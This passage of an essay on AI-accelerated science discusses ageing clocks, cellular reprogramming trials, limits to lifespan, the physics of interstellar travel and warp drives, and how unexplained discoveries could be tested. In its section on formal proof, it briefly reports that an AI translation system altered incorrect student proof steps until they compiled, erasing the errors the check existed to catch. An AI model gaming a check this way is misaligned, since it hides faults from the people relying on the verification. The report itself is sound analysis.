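Ageing clocks may be measuring a real quantity that biologists have yet to define, much as people built useful thermometers long before physicists could explain what temperature was. If so, a machine has found signs of a concept that people lack. But good thermometers give similar readings, and different ageing clocks often give the same person quite different ages. *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* (2024) notes that "biological age" still has no precise, generally accepted definition, although the idea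 is decades old.

The clocks might also be tracking changes that don't affect health. Gladyshev's group sorted age-related methylation changes into co-ordinated, mixed and mostly random ones. Random changes can indicate age accurately, as radioactive decay does, without causing anything else to age.

Treatments have changed the readings of some clocks, but the results are hard to interpret. In a trial published in 2019, nine men took growth hormone and two other drugs for a year, and their clock age fell by about a year and a half, but there was no control group. In CALERIE, a larger randomised trial of 220 adults, most participants tried to cut their calories by a quarter for two years. One clock, which measures the pace of ageing, slowed by 2–3% in the calorie-cutting group, but two others that estimate biological age showed no significant change. Ageing 3% more slowly for two years would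 save only about three weeks, which those two clocks could easily miss, so the different results don't prove that the clocks measure different things.

Nobody has shown that lowering a person's reading on an ageing clock makes that person live longer. Gladyshev and colleagues asked whether someone whose biological age falls after quitting smoking has been rejuvenated. Slightly more respondents disagreed than agreed, and only 13 were neutral. Researchers who trust the same measurement can evidently still disagree about what a change in it means.

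### Making cells young again

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, which can become any kind of cell in the body. Doing this in a living person would be dangerous, because the cells would lose their identity and might form tumours. In partial reprogramming, researchers briefly switch on some of these genes, hoping to make a cell work like a younger one without changing what kind of cell it is.

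The first human trial of the method began in 2026. It tests ER-100, a gene therapy that uses three of Yamanaka's four genes and leaves out the one most closely linked to cancer. The therapy comes from Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes a doctor injecting it into the eye of a man with glaucoma in April, and Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, reported in June that the first participant had been treated.

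凤凰网's *"返老还童"疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the trial's design. The trial will have up to 18 participants, 12 with glaucoma and six with another optic nerve disease. A harmless virus carries the genes into the eye. The patient then takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, for eight weeks to keep the genes switched on.

In October, the company presented results for the first three patients, who had received the lowest dose. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the treatment appears safe so far and that two patients show early signs of better vision. These results came on day 56, when the antibiotic course was due to end, so they don't show whether the improvement lasts. With three patients and no control group, the improvement could also be due to chance or to practice at taking vision tests.

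The trial could eventually help decide between theories of ageing. When dividing cells become younger after reprogramming, Gladyshev could argue that they have diluted their damage by dividing. The nerve cells that glaucoma harms do not divide, so lasting recovery in them would be better evidence for Sinclair's account. It would not be conclusive, because the treatment might also make the cells repair damage.

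AI has already improved the tools. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing, used a small language model trained on proteins to redesign two of the proteins that Yamanaka's genes produce. There are around 10^1000 possible versions, far too many to test. Over 30% of the model's versions of one protein, SOX2, worked better than the natural one, although they differed from it by more than 100 of its 317 building blocks on average. In conventional searches, fewer than 10% of candidates usually succeed.

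In the laboratory, cells with the best redesigned proteins showed more than 50 times as much of certain stem cell markers. They also showed less DNA damage after exposure to a harmful drug. OpenAI notes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Retro.

The 50-fold figure measures progress towards a full stem cell, but partial reprogramming is meant to stop before that stage. Pushing cells harder towards it could make the treatment more dangerous in a living body unless doctors can control the process precisely. The AI also worked within Yamanaka's concept and did not supply a new one.

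Treating a whole body is much harder than treating an eye. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), co-written by the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks, expresses doubt that anyone could reprogramme all of a person's cells without serious side effects. An eye is small and partly sealed off from the rest of the body, and doctors can examine it directly, so success there would not show that reprogramming the whole body is safe.

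### The dispute over radical life extension

S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois at Chicago predicted in 1990 that average life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested the prediction with data from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and eight of the longest-lived countries. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that life expectancy gains had slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are likely to reach 100. The team also calculated that if life expectancy had kept rising at its twentieth-century pace, about a fifth of Japanese women would live past 120.

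The Gompertz law predicts this slowdown if medicine lowers the level of risk but doesn't change its slope. Each further eight years of life requires halving a risk that is already low. The data cannot show what a treatment that changed the slope would do, because nobody had such a treatment between 1990 and 2019. Olshansky's team makes the same exception, calling radical life extension implausible "unless" new technologies address ageing itself.

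A researcher who studies centenarians told Gizmodo that demographers use the past to predict the future, though he too thinks there is a "roof" on longevity. Interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), the biologist William Mair points out that the average lifespan rose over the period but the maximum did not change.

Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, thinks this is because doctors have treated diseases and left ageing alone. Restricted diets, rapamycin and genetic changes all extend the maximum lifespan of animals, and he sees no fixed limit in humans either. Gompertz had suggested something similar after noticing that the death rate seemed to level off at about 25% a year from the age of 92. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* disputes such figures for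 very old people. But even if Gompertz was right, only about 1 in 5,600 people who reached 92 would live to 122, the current record, so the lack of a fixed limit would not by itself allow many people to live much longer.

The most optimistic argument comes from Aubrey de Grey, who popularised the idea of "escape velocity", a point at which medicine improves so quickly that people's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking. In a 2004 radio debate, Sinclair suggested that medicine could extend lifespan only modestly, by perhaps 30%. His opponent, the bioethicist Leon Kass, who worries about extreme life extension, replied that modest success in science often leads to advances far beyond what anyone expected. De Grey (2004) agreed with Kass on this point in *Escape Velocity*.

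Under the Gompertz law, a person's risk of death doubles every eight years, so to keep it constant, medicine would have to halve the risk at each age every eight years, indefinitely. Life expectancy in rich countries rose by about three years per decade for most of the twentieth century, equivalent to halving the risk about every 27 years. That figure overstates the progress for adults, because many of the gains came from saving children. De Grey therefore needs either a sustained rate of progress that medicine has never achieved, or a treatment that repairs old bodies enough to reset the risk. Fast AI research might supply either one, but nobody has yet achieved such a repair in a person.

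### Why proof would take decades

Suppose an AI found a pill that lengthened by a quarter the time it takes for a person's risk of death to double. For someone who started taking it at 40, it would be worth nearly as much as a pill that halved the risk of death immediately. But it would be far harder to test, because its effect would start at zero and build up slowly. The death rate among people taking it would be only 8% lower than among others of the same age after five years, and 29% lower after 20 years.

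By the usual statistical standards, a five-year trial in 65-year-old men could detect the halving of risk with about 1,000 volunteers. Detecting the slower doubling would take around 180,000 volunteers over five years, or about 17,000 over ten. The ten-year trial would be possible but expensive, and even then nobody would know whether the effect continued at 90 or 110. Proving that a pill taken from age 50 lets people reach 130 would take 80 years, even if Amodei is right that AI will compress a century of biology into a decade.

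Researchers can shorten the wait by testing treatments first in mice, whose risk of death doubles every few months, though many treatments that work in mice fail in people. In human trials, they can count the first serious disease of old age as well as deaths. The proposed TAME trial of metformin would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and record heart attacks, strokes, cancers, dementia and deaths together. The trial would show whether the drug delays several diseases at once, as slower ageing should.

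A reliable ageing clock would save even more time. At a workshop described in *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, Gladyshev named the lack of good biomarkers as one of the field's main challenges. But a stand-in measure can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign, until a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

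As with a marker for Alzheimer's disease, researchers would first have to show that changes in an ageing clock predict what later happens to people. To avoid a long wait, they could start with stored blood from old trials that have already followed participants for decades. This would work only if some of the treatments tested in those trials had slowed ageing, and nobody knows whether any did. A better theory could help by identifying which molecular changes drive the others, so researchers would know which to measure.

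## Does interstellar travel wait on new physics?

Interstellar travel needs new physics only if the ship has to travel faster than light. Known physics allows a ship to reach the nearest star within a human lifetime, though nobody can yet build one or pay for it. Faster-than-light travel would need either a kind of matter nobody knows how to make in useful amounts or a theory that replaces today's.

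Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 4.2 light-years away. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip would take 42 years, which a healthy 30-year-old could survive and a much longer-lived person might not mind. Today's spacecraft are far slower. *Fermi Explorer team plans to launch a probe* (Boyle, 2026) describes a group near Seattle that wants to raise $15 million for a probe that would take 80,000 years. In *NASA has launched five interstellar missions*, Plait objects that the project addresses a question people have already answered.

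### What a tenth of light speed costs

A ship of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy

E = mc² (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

where c is the speed of light. For a ship of 1,000 tonnes at a tenth of light speed, this comes to about 4.5 × 10^20 joules. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 6 × 10^20 joules, so the ship would carry about nine months of it. To stop at the other end, it would have to get rid of the same amount.

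That is a huge amount of energy, but growth in the world's energy supply could make it feasible. The supply rose by 1.7% in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate for 137 years, the ship would need less than a month's supply.

Getting the energy into the ship is harder. A rocket moves by throwing mass backwards, and it has to carry the fuel it will burn later as well as the fuel it is burning now. The rocket equation describes the result:

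Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the change in speed, u is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the starting mass and m₁ is the mass left once the fuel is used up. The fuel needed therefore grows exponentially with the change in speed.

The best chemical rockets have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. To reach a tenth of light speed, or 30,000 kilometres per second, such a rocket would need a starting mass about 10^2,900 times its final mass, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A chemical rocket that burned a million tonnes of fuel for every tonne it delivered would reach 62 kilometres per second and take about 20,000 years to get to Proxima Centauri.

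Better chemistry would not help much, because chemical bonds store too little energy. Nuclear fusion releases more than 20 million times as much energy per kilogram as burning hydrogen. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates exhaust speeds for three kinds of nuclear or antimatter rocket. The table applies the relativistic rocket equation to these estimates.

| Energy source | Exhaust speed, as a share of light speed | Starting mass per tonne delivered at a tenth of light speed | Starting mass per tonne if the ship also stops |
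|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 0.0015% | 10^2,900 tonnes | 10^5,800 tonnes |
| Fission | 4% | 13 tonnes | 160 tonnes |
| Fusion | 8.4% | 3.3 tonnes | 11 tonnes |
| Antimatter | 57% | 1.2 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes |

These figures are generous. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the engines and structure make up only 5% of the rocket and that the rocket can burn even those at the end. They admit that their fission estimate, which assumes 90% of the theoretical maximum, is perhaps their least cautious. Their fusion fuel also contains tritium, half of which decays every 12 years, so more than 90% of it would be gone by the time a ship reached Proxima and needed to brake. Engineers would have to use a stable fuel, such as deuterium and helium-3, which is harder to ignite. Physicists have made only billionths of a gram of antimatter.

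Dust is another danger. At a tenth of light speed, a grain about a tenth of a millimetre across would hit with the energy of a grenade. Shielding, engine weight and fuel are engineering problems, though a new concept could make one of them much easier. For example, a compact way to confine a fusion reaction would help interstellar travel more than any change to the theory of gravity that physicists have proposed so far.

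### Leaving the fuel at home

A light sail avoids the rocket equation because the energy source stays behind. Light carries momentum, so a beam of power P that bounces off a perfect mirror pushes it with a force of 2P/c, where c is the speed of light. Even a beam of 100 gigawatts, the output of about a hundred large power stations, would push with only about 670 newtons, the weight of an average adult.

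That is plenty for a very small spacecraft. In 2016 the billionaire Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send probes weighing about as much as a paperclip to Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes a design in which lasers on the ground would shine 100 gigawatts at a sail about four metres wide for ten minutes, bringing the probe to a fifth of light speed. It would fly past Proxima about 20 years later.

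The same beam would need more than 1,400 years to bring a 1,000-tonne ship to a tenth of light speed. Doing it in ten years would take about 14 terawatts of light, three-quarters of the power the whole world uses, and by the end the lasers would have to hit a sail half a light-year away. Light sails are therefore much better suited to probes than to people.

Starshot is on hold. James Benford, a physicist who led its sail team, insists in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026) that its backers paused it in 2024 and have not cancelled it. He says the first phase was only meant to look for fatal flaws and found credible solutions to the main problems. Scientific American also reports that the teams found nothing technically wrong with the basic plan. Milner had promised $100 million, but Philip Lubin, whose research inspired Starshot, calculates that the project spent about $4.5 million, while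 Benford puts the figure at $25 million.

Most of the remaining obstacles are matters of scale and money. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026), Benford describes an array of 100 million small lasers whose light waves must all stay in step, and says its size and power are about five orders of magnitude beyond current technology. Laser power now costs about $100 a watt, so 100 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion. Starshot needs the price to fall to one to five cents a watt, which would bring the total down to between $1 billion and $5 billion. The probe would also have to send its results home, and the goal is only 100 kilobytes, about one small photograph. Governments would have to approve construction of the laser, since it would also be a weapon.

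New ideas have already helped with the sail. A flat mirror soon slides off a beam, because reflected light pushes it only at right angles to its surface. A sail shaped like a cone or a bowl can return to the middle of the beam, but curved sails are hard to make several metres wide and less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Researchers found that a fine pattern on a flat sail can scatter light sideways, which pushes the sail back to the middle. This uses long-known optics, but it replaces a difficult manufacturing problem with an easier one. The pattern adds weight, though, and nobody has yet made a patterned sail of the right size.

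*Pentagonal Photonic Crystal Mirrors* (2024) used a neural network to search for patterns that would let a sail get up to speed in a shorter distance. It also reports making a film 200 nanometres thick and 60 millimetres square, with more than a billion tiny features. *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years* (Greenwood, 2026) presents this film as the breakthrough, but covering a sail five metres across would take about 5,500 of them. The network improved a kind of mirror that engineers already understood, so this is a useful design rather than a new concept.

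Other work is at an early stage. *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* (Williams, 2026) reports on two student experiments with sails, including one that released free-flying sails in orbit. Theorists are still finding complications. *The Hidden Physics Complicating Interstellar Lightsails* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes one of these, a drag from light that affects very fast sails.

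### Slow ships and very small ones

Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a slower ship can be much heavier for the same energy. At 1% of light speed, a ship of 100,000 tonnes, about as heavy as a large aircraft carrier, would have the same kinetic energy (4.5 × 10^20 joules) as the 1,000-tonne ship at 10%. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, even a fission rocket could speed it up and stop it with less than a tonne of fuel per tonne of ship. But the trip would take 420 years, so the people who arrived would be distant descendants of those who left.

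The difficulty with such a generation ship is sustaining a small, sealed world. In 1991, eight people began a two-year stay inside Biosphere 2, a sealed set of artificial ecosystems under glass in Arizona. The oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in. If a generation ship requires a new concept, it may be one from ecology or from the study of how small societies stay peaceful.

Leaving early also makes little sense if a later ship will be much faster. Edwin Turner, a Princeton astrophysicist who worked on Starshot, compares such projects with medieval cathedrals. Builders could spend 200 years on a cathedral because their methods hardly changed, but little of what an engineer did 200 years ago would help with a major technology today.

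Armstrong and Sandberg avoid the problem of passengers by proposing machines that copy themselves. Each would land on an asteroid or planet, build what it needed from local material and make more probes. A 1980 engineering study estimated that such a machine would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg think 30 grams is reasonable. They point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a large tree that runs on sunlight and makes more acorns.

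A 30-gram machine carrying enough fusion fuel to stop from a tenth of light speed would weigh about 100 grams at launch. Launching it would take as much energy as the world uses in five seconds, assuming half of that energy is wasted. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours of the sun's output could launch probes to every reachable galaxy, once people had taken Mercury apart to build solar collectors.

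They call their method exploratory engineering, which means asking what known physics permits and what people could plausibly build one day. They concede that the first question is much easier than the second. Their calculation shows that energy is no barrier, but it relies on difficult inventions that don't exist yet. An acorn grows in soil full of water and microbes and takes its carbon from the air, but an asteroid has no such soil or air. No one knows how to make a fusion engine that weighs a few grams, either.

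They mainly wanted to ask why we see no probes from elsewhere, since they estimate that millions of galaxies are close enough to have sent some. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a simpler model of the same puzzle by the researcher Kipping. The absence of probes may mean that nobody else is out there, but it is also weak evidence that self-copying probes are harder to build than we would expect from the energy figures.

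### How a warp drive would work

In special relativity, nothing can overtake light. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, space can stretch and shrink, and the rule is only that nothing can overtake a light ray right beside it. Very distant galaxies already recede from us faster than light because the space between us and them is expanding.

In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre applied this to a spaceship. *The warp drive* (1994) describes a bubble in which space contracts in front of the ship and expands behind it. In units where light travels at speed 1, the separation ds between two nearby events is given by

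ds² = −dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²

The function f is 1 inside the bubble and drops to 0 outside, where the formula becomes the one for ordinary flat spacetime. Inside the bubble, a ship moving at speed v has dx = v dt, so the bracket is zero and the ship is effectively at rest in moving space. The formula sets no limit on v. The crew would feel no acceleration, and their clocks would keep time with clocks at home.

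The problem is the matter needed to bend space this way. Einstein's equations link the shape of spacetime to the matter and energy in it. Physicists usually start with the matter and work out the shape, but Alcubierre chose the shape and worked out the matter. *Novel Realizations of Warp Drive Spacetimes as Solutions of General Relativity* (2026) calls this approach Synge's G-method. Almost any smooth shape satisfies the equations if the matter can have any properties, so a warp drive that solves them may still be impossible to build.

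For Alcubierre's bubble, the energy density that observers at rest in the local space would measure is

−(1/8π) × (v²ρ²/4r²) × (df/dr)²

where r is the distance from the centre of the bubble and ρ is the distance from the line of travel. Everything after the minus sign is a square, so no choice of speed or wall can make the energy positive. Doubling the speed makes it four times as negative.

Quantum theory does allow small regions of negative energy, for example between two metal plates very close together, so Alcubierre left the possibility open. Physicists later calculated that a faster-than-light bubble would need an absurd amount of negative energy in a wall vastly thinner than an atom, as Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026) recount in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*. Other designs reduced the amount, but the crew still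 could not create or control the bubble at will, and radiation building up at its edge would probably destroy it. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a ship that did arrive might irradiate its destination.

### Drives that claim to avoid negative energy

Lentz (2022) claimed in *Hyper-Fast Positive Energy Warp Drives* that his faster-than-light design used only positive energy. *Introducing Physical Warp Drives* (2021) had already not accepted an earlier version of this claim, and other physicists have since concluded that the design breaks the usual energy rules.

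Part of the dispute arises because the energy density at a point depends on how the observer is moving, so it may be positive for one observer and negative for another who is flying past. Le (2026), in *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*, tested four well-known designs for every possible direction of light through the bubble wall and found violations of energy conditions in all four. In one design, checking only the standard observer missed about 73% of the violations of the rule against negative energy at the sampled points. Le's program uses JAX, a software library written for machine learning, to calculate the curvature of spacetime more exactly, but the test itself is established mathematics that people chose.

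Slower-than-light designs do better at satisfying the energy conditions. Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues (2024), in *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution*, add a shell of ordinary matter and report that their drive satisfies them all. Le notes that Barzegar and colleagues question whether the matter assumed in that paper fits the shape of spacetime it describes. Even if it does, the drive moves at a constant speed below that of light, and *Introducing Physical Warp Drives* points out that such an object has to be pushed like any other mass to get it moving. A traveller would therefore need rockets to accelerate the shell as well as the ship, and the shell would need more thrust than the ship.

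Stability is a separate problem. *Alien Warp Drives May Have Left Trails Through Space, Scientists Say* (Tangermann, 2024) reports on researchers who know of no kind of matter that would hold a warp bubble steady. In most cases, the bubble would disperse or collapse. Space Daily's *In 2026, physicists allowed an Alcubierre-shaped warp field to evolve* (2026) describes a similar problem in a calculation that let the bubble change over time instead of fixing its shape in advance.

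Nobody has proved that every possible design for faster-than-light travel must fail. One theorem shows that such travel needs negative energy, but Le reports a dispute over whether the theorem's assumptions cover Alcubierre's warp bubble.

### A reply that arrives before the question

Even a working faster-than-light drive would cause trouble, because it could send messages into the past. Suppose a ship carries a message from Earth to a star four light-years away in one year. According to special relativity, someone moving in the same direction at speed u (as a fraction of light speed) measures the time between departure and arrival as

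t′ = (t − ux)/√(1 − u²)

with t in years and x in light-years. For t = 1, x = 4 and u = 0.5, the answer is about −1.15 years. By this traveller's clocks, the message arrived more than a year before it left.

This is odd, but it causes no contradiction unless the traveller replies. Suppose the traveller is passing the star when the message arrives, and sends a reply with an equally good drive, one that covers four light-years in a year by the traveller's own measurements. The reply reaches Earth 52 days before the original message left. People on Earth could read it and decide not to send the message, but then the traveller would have had nothing to reply to.

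The loop might be avoided if the drive worked only relative to one special state of motion, but then the principle that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion would be false. It might also be avoided if some effect always destroyed the second ship, as Stephen Hawking conjectured. Alcubierre notes that his bubble creates no such loop, but thinks it would probably not be very difficult to design a similar one that does.

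### Could a better theory lift the limit?

Experts have been wrong about what is impossible, as people who hope for new physics often point out, but a new theory still has to explain the old measurements. At low speeds, Einstein's formula for kinetic energy gives almost the same answer as Newton's ½mv². Newton's answer is less than 1% too low for the 1,000-tonne ship at a tenth of light speed, and about two parts in a billion too low for the Voyager 1 probe. Even if Kuhn was right that the two theories use different concepts of mass, anyone can compare their predictions.

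Physicists have tested the light-speed limit at very high energies. The Large Hadron Collider gives protons so much energy that, under Newton's physics, they would travel at 120 times the speed of light. They actually travel about three metres per second slower than light. A future theory may explain this differently, but it would still have to predict the same speed for those protons.

This argument applies only to what people have tested. General relativity kept every successful prediction of special relativity but still changed "nothing can go faster than light" to "nothing can go faster than light locally", and Alcubierre used that loophole. A theory of quantum gravity might reveal another. But it would have to depend on conditions unlike those of any experiment so far, and a crew might have to create those conditions around their ship.

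In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists already know all the particles and forces that matter to everyday objects, so surprises in ordinary conditions are very unlikely. In quantum field theory, if an unknown particle could noticeably affect the atoms in a table, physicists could also create it by smashing ordinary particles together. They have searched and found none, so any undiscovered particles must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly connected to ordinary matter to noticeably affect everyday objects. Sensitive experiments also rule out any unknown long-range force strong enough to affect them noticeably.

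Today's physical theories are incomplete. They do not explain what dark matter is, and nobody has reconciled gravity with quantum mechanics. Carroll accepts this, and his claim excludes black holes, the early universe and dark matter. A spaceship is made of ordinary matter, though, and dark matter would be hard to use as fuel because it barely interacts with ordinary matter. Dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is slightly more encouraging because it seems to break one of the four energy conditions that Le tests. But a warp drive would have to break the conditions that rule out negative energy, and dark energy does not seem to break those.

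Nuclear energy is a better precedent for the optimists. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated that the sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, because he knew of no energy source that could have kept it going longer. The discovery of nuclear energy overturned his estimate without breaking any law that physicists had tested, and it is why a fusion rocket is worth discussing. Carroll's argument implies that another discovery of that kind is less likely now, since physicists in 1862 had not yet found the electron.

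His argument leaves much more room for new materials. In 1986 two physicists in Zurich found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any material known before. Physicists knew all the particles and forces involved, but they had not predicted this behavior, and they still disagree about how such materials work. A concept that explained them might lead to lighter magnets for a fusion engine, which engineers could test in a laboratory before anyone built a ship.

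## How could people test and use a discovery they do not understand?

People can often test a discovery they don't understand by having a program check a proof, comparing predictions with what happens, running a trial, or building a device and switching it on. But these checks cover only the cases tested, and understanding helps people predict what will happen in others. For example, doctors know that penicillin attacks bacteria by damaging their cell walls. The viruses that cause colds have no cell walls, so doctors can tell without a trial that penicillin won't cure a cold. If doctors didn't understand how the drug worked, they would have to find this out by experiment.

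| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A formal statement that differs from what people meant |
| Successful prediction | The method is accurate on cases like those tested | Failure in new conditions, or when somebody intervenes |
| Randomised trial | The treatment probably caused the average difference between the groups | Rare harms, late harms, and effects on other kinds of patient |
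| Working device | It works in the conditions of the test | Wear, and conditions nobody tried |

### Proving the wrong statement

A formal proof gives the strongest guarantee, but only about the exact statement in the code. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set (such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive) has a highest value. One faulty version omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. Another says only that for every point y in the set, there is a point x where the function is at least as high as it is at y. This is true of any function, because x can be y itself. A proof assistant would accept a proof of this trivial statement, and a careless reader might think it had confirmed the theorem.

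Software that translates ordinary mathematics into code can introduce such errors. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of the 117 incorrect ones. This often happened because a student's mistake stopped the code from compiling, and the system revised the step until it compiled, which corrected the mistake that the check was meant to catch.

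Bugs in the checking program are less of a worry than they were. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. In response, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean now comes with several extra checkers. One has a proof that its method can never accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind it contains none. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and mathematicians used the checker on the Riemann proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

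People still have to check that the statement is the right one, and they do not always do so. In mid-November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on the Lean code that came with about 45% of OpenAI's October papers.

### Testing a drug

To justify a treatment, doctors need to know what happens when they intervene, and accurate predictions alone don't show this. A falling barometer predicts a storm, for example, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent it. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn against the "prediction–explanation fallacy" of treating an accurate model as an explanation when it may bear little relation to the process that produced the data.

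A randomised trial can test whether a drug works even if nobody knows how it works. Chance decides which patients get the drug, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck, and a large difference in their outcomes probably comes from the drug.

Rare harms are easy to miss, though. Suppose a drug causes fatal liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it during trials. The chance that none of them suffers liver failure is

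(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 74%

If a million people take a drug that kills one in 10,000, about 100 will die. A trial of 3,000 patients could miss this risk. As a rule of thumb, when a harm affects none of n patients, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, which for 3,000 patients is one in 1,000.

Harms that appear years later are even harder to detect. From about 1940, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. A trial published in 1953 found that it did not work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971 researchers linked the drug to a rare cancer in the patients' daughters, which typically appeared in their teens or early twenties. The trial would have had to follow the children for two decades to find the cancer.

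Knowing how a drug works helps doctors decide which harms to look for. If it blocks a protein that the heart also uses, they can monitor patients' hearts. With a drug nobody understands, they would have to watch for any kind of harm and keep following patients long after approval.

### Testing a treatment for ageing

A life-extending pill would have to be much safer than a drug for a fatal disease, because healthy people would take it for decades. Suppose about 1 in 575 users would die each year without the pill, roughly the risk the Gompertz formula gives for 40-year-old American men. A pill that killed one extra user in 10,000 each year would raise that risk by about 6%. By the usual statistical standards, a ten-year trial would need at least 280,000 volunteers in each group to detect the increase. Even that trial would miss a cancer that took 20 years to develop.

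Doctors could start with people in their seventies, who would gain from the pill sooner and have less time to develop late side effects. That would be sensible, but they would learn little about how 50 years of treatment affects someone who starts at 30.

### Testing a spacecraft

Engineers can test a machine more freely than doctors can test a drug, because they can run it until it breaks. But the test has to resemble real use. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up after roughly a thousand flights each because repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked the metal. De Havilland had put a test cabin through many thousands of pressure changes without a failure, but it had first exposed it to unusually high pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal around the weak points. Investigators could work this out because engineers already had the concept of metal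 fatigue.

A starship would be difficult to test realistically. A trial run to Proxima Centauri at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years, and the results would take another four to reach Earth. A slower flight would not test the ship hard enough, because a grain of dust hits with only a hundredth as much energy at 1% of light speed as at 10%. Engineers could test the shields and engines separately, but they could miss faults in how the parts work together.

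Small probes would help because people could launch many of them. To be 95% confident that at least 19 in 20 will arrive, engineers would need 59 successes in a row, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. That many launches might be affordable for probes that weigh a few grams, but not for ships of 1,000 tonnes. A small probe's success would also be weak evidence that a crew would survive.

Physicists could easily test whether a drive was faster than light, even if nobody understood the theory behind it. They could race a small probe against a pulse of light over a few million kilometres. If the probe arrived first, the claim would be hard to dispute, though they would still not know whether the drive was safe for a crew.

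### Would unexplained discoveries go unused?

In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Carter points out that findings must pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators before they help people. If AI systems express their findings in concepts people lack, even useful discoveries could be lost in a mass of output that no institution can interpret. Carter distinguishes this problem from interpretability research, which is about seeing inside a model rather than using its output.

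Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and lithium for bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century, though researchers still debate how they work. Carter therefore goes too far when he writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". American regulators require evidence that a drug is safe and effective, but they can approve it even if nobody knows its mechanism, though its label must include that fact.

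Carter anticipates this reply. He grants that metformin's mechanism is still partly unknown, but says the drug came out of a long chain of human experiments, while an AI's discovery might not. That history gave doctors early evidence about safety, but a new molecule can also go through animal studies and clinical trials, whether a person or an AI designed it.

People mainly need to understand the instructions: what to make, who should take it, how much, and what counts as success. An AI could give these in ordinary words even if people couldn't follow its reasons. Testing and using the discovery is harder if the instructions themselves depend on a concept people lack. Suppose a drug helps only patients whom a neural network can identify but doctors can't. A trial could test the drug and the network together, but changing the network later might change who gets the drug, so regulators would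 have to approve a fixed version of the network or ask for new evidence when it changes.

Carter's worry about the amount of output is more serious, because people have to choose what to test. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 treatments, of which 10 work, and nobody can tell which are promising. By the usual standards, a trial detects 80% of treatments that work and wrongly passes about 2.5% of those that don't. After one trial each, about 8 good treatments and 25 useless ones would pass. A second round would leave about 6 good ones and perhaps one useless one, but researchers would have run more than 1,000 trials. If they understood the ideas well enough to discard the worst 900 first, they would save most of that effort. An AI with a good record of ranking its own proposals could also narrow the list, whether or not people understood the ranking.

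Carter proposes new databases for AI findings and a "translation layer" between human and AI science, including systems built to explain discoveries rather than make them. He doesn't want research to slow down.

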